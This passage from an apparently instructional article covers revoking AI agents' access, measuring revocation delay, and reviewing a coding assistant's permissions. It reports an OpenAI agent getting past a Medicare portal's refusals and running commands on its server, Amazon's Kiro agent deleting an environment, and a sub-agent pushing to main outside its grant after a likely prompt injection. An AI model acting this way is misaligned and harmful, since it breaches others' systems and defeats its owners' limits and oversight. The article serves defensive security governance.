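4. **Running sessions.** Close them separately, because a database connection or a logged-in browser may keep working after the credential has gone.
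5. **Sub-agents.** Stop them, and revoke any credentials of their own.
6. **Scheduled jobs.** Remove them, and look for other lasting access the agent created, such as a collaborator it invited to a repository.
7. **Data already read.** Delete it from the agent's context, memory and files, and replace any password or key the agent saw. Nobody can recall data that has left the organisation, so the data's owner needs to know what may have gone.

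The team should save a copy of the session in separate storage before the last step, because deleting the agent's memory also destroys evidence. In an emergency, the security team can start by suspending the agent's whole identity, unless the agent shares it with a person, as the assistant does with Dana.

Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders surveyed by Delinea had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations could revoke a credential immediately but needed more time to end the session. Delinea sells software for controlling access, so it benefits from results like these. The 42% also doesn't measure how much access remained in place, since staff may remove it by hand or a token may expire.

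### Measuring the delay

Revocation delay is the time from the decision to revoke access until the last moment any route still allows it. If *t*₀ is the time of the decision and *t*ᵢ is the last time route *i* works, the delay is max(*t*ᵢ) − *t*₀. Averaging the delays would hide the route that took longest to close, which an attacker could use longest.

A team can measure the delay with a drill in a test copy. It sets up the agent with an open session, a sub-agent and a scheduled job, and a script makes a harmless permitted call through each route every five seconds. Someone orders the revocation at a recorded time. The calls continue, and the service's own log shows when each route last worked. For the coding assistant, the results could look like this:

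| Route | Last success after the order | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Push tool | 5 seconds | The host checks the register before each push |
| Shell command with the GitHub token | 3 minutes | Somebody had to find the token and delete it |
| Sub-agent | 3 minutes | It used the same token |
| Scheduled job through the MCP server | Still working after 24 hours | The server's classic token was not in the register |

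The revocation delay is more than 24 hours, although two people who read only the first three rows might agree that the drill went well. Because the calls are five seconds apart, each measured time could be up to five seconds too short. The script has to trigger the job itself, because a job that normally runs at night makes no calls during the day, and its access would look revoked even if it still worked.

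A team that waits for credentials to expire can work out the delay from the register and the token. For Dana's grant, it was 40 minutes. An agent that makes a call every five seconds could make 480 calls in that time, and the push to the main branch at 10:34 took only one.

Revocation delay does not include the time before anyone notices a problem. Respondents to Delinea's survey often took a day or longer to detect the most recent case of an AI tool or agent accessing data outside its intended scope. A report should therefore give detection time separately from revocation delay.

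### The Medicare portal

When an agent gets into someone else's system, the agent's owner may be the only party who knows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after OpenAI asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Australian ministers told reporters that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent had found a way around the refusals, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

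Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later email explaining what had happened. Without an account or password, the model had sent instructions through the server's public interface and made the server carry them out. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

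| Date in eastern Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
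| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Australia's announcement makes the breach public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the intrusion to 18 June, the US date at the time, and OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. By those dates, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to report it. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

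Checking the facts is reasonable, but a system's owner needs to fix the vulnerability while the checking goes on. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. European data protection law already works this way for breaches of personal data. An organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator and can supply further information in stages.

OpenAI's email contained the important facts, but sending it to an inbox that staff checked once a day caused further delay. An agent's owner should send such a notice to a named security contact and telephone if nobody confirms receipt. Services Australia shares some of the responsibility, because it had not detected the intrusion itself and the news took nine days to reach the national officials.

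A register of grants would not have listed this access, because nobody had granted it. The owner needs logs of what the agent did outside the owner's organisation, and someone has to read them soon enough to act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making a named executive accountable for the risks from both the organisation's own use of AI and attackers' use of it. That executive could also decide when to notify an outsider if the technical staff are still unsure.

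There is no common deadline for such notices yet. In September, after criticism over a different incident, OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case.

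CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately. But the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the proposals set no rule or start date. For now, organisations should write their own reporting deadline into the agent's register entry.

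### The dispute over Kiro

An outage at AWS shows that ownership can be unclear even inside one company. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to its unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool.

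These accounts are largely compatible. If somebody misconfigured the access, Kiro's effective permissions were wider than its owner intended, and that is a finding about the grant regardless of who or what made the destructive call. The choice of action still matters, because a person with the same access might have repaired the environment without deleting it.

The term "user error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro, the person who configured the role and the team responsible for the environment may each have assumed that one of the others was checking the access. In Delinea's survey, only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it.

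### A report on the coding assistant

The report on Dana's assistant could fit on one page. Suppose Ravi, who handles the team's security, does the review after a colleague finds the altered script in repository A. Each count is the number of tool-and-repository pairs on GitHub.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Coding assistant 7, configuration 12; owner Dana |
| Review | By Ravi, 8 October 2026, after an unexplained change to A |
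| Scope | Task T-88 on 6 October; the host, the MCP server and GitHub |
| Nominal permissions | 3: list issues, read files and push to "fix/" branches, all in A |
| Effective permissions | Up to 2,000, of which up to 800 can write |
| Required permissions | 3, the same as the nominal ones |
| Exercised permissions | 3, including a push outside the permitted branches |
| Tests not run | The AWS key; whether a sub-agent can start another; whether a changed script can expose the web server's password |
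| Next review | 8 January 2027, or at the next change of model, tool, instructions, owner or task |

The findings follow in order of urgency:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 7a pushed commit 5d20 to main outside grant G-31, probably after a prompt injection | Stop builds of A, reverse the commit and replace the web server's password | Ravi | 8 October, noon |
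| The MCP server holds an unregistered token for all 50 repositories, with no expiry | Delete it and issue a token for A only | Dana | 8 October, 17:00 |
| Shell commands bypass the branch limit | Have GitHub block direct pushes to main, and require approval for shell commands | Dana | 9 October |
| The assistant's token outlives its grant by 40 minutes | Delete tokens automatically when a grant ends | Ravi | 23 October |
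| GitHub's record does not identify the sub-agent | Give each sub-agent its own credential | Ravi | 6 November |

The nominal, required and exercised counts are each three, even though the sub-agent broke the terms of its grant. A push to main and a push to "fix/212" count as the same pair, so the report needs to include the findings as well as the totals. The effective count is an upper limit for the GitHub tools and excludes the shell.

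The person who fixes a finding should not also close it. Ravi can check that Dana has replaced the MCP server's token by trying to read a private repository through the server, which should now fail. If Dana has deleted the classic token but the server has another classic token in its settings, the attempt will succeed and the finding should stay open. Another colleague should check Ravi's fixes, and each test that nobody has run should get an owner and a date.
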